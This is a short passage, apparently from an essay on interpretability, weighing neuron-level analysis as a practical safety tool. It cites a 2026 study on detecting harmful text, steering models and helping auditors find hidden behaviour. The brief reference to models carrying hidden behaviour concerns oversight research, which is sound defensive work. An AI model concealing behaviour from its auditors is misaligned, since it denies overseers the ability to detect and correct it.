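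Neurons have so far done fairly well by the pragmatic side's standard, which is whether a tool is useful and takes little effort. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested them on safety tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no training. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. The ambitious side would have a much stronger case if somebody used an understanding of a model's neurons to predict a serious failure that neither probes nor reading the model's written reasoning had revealed.
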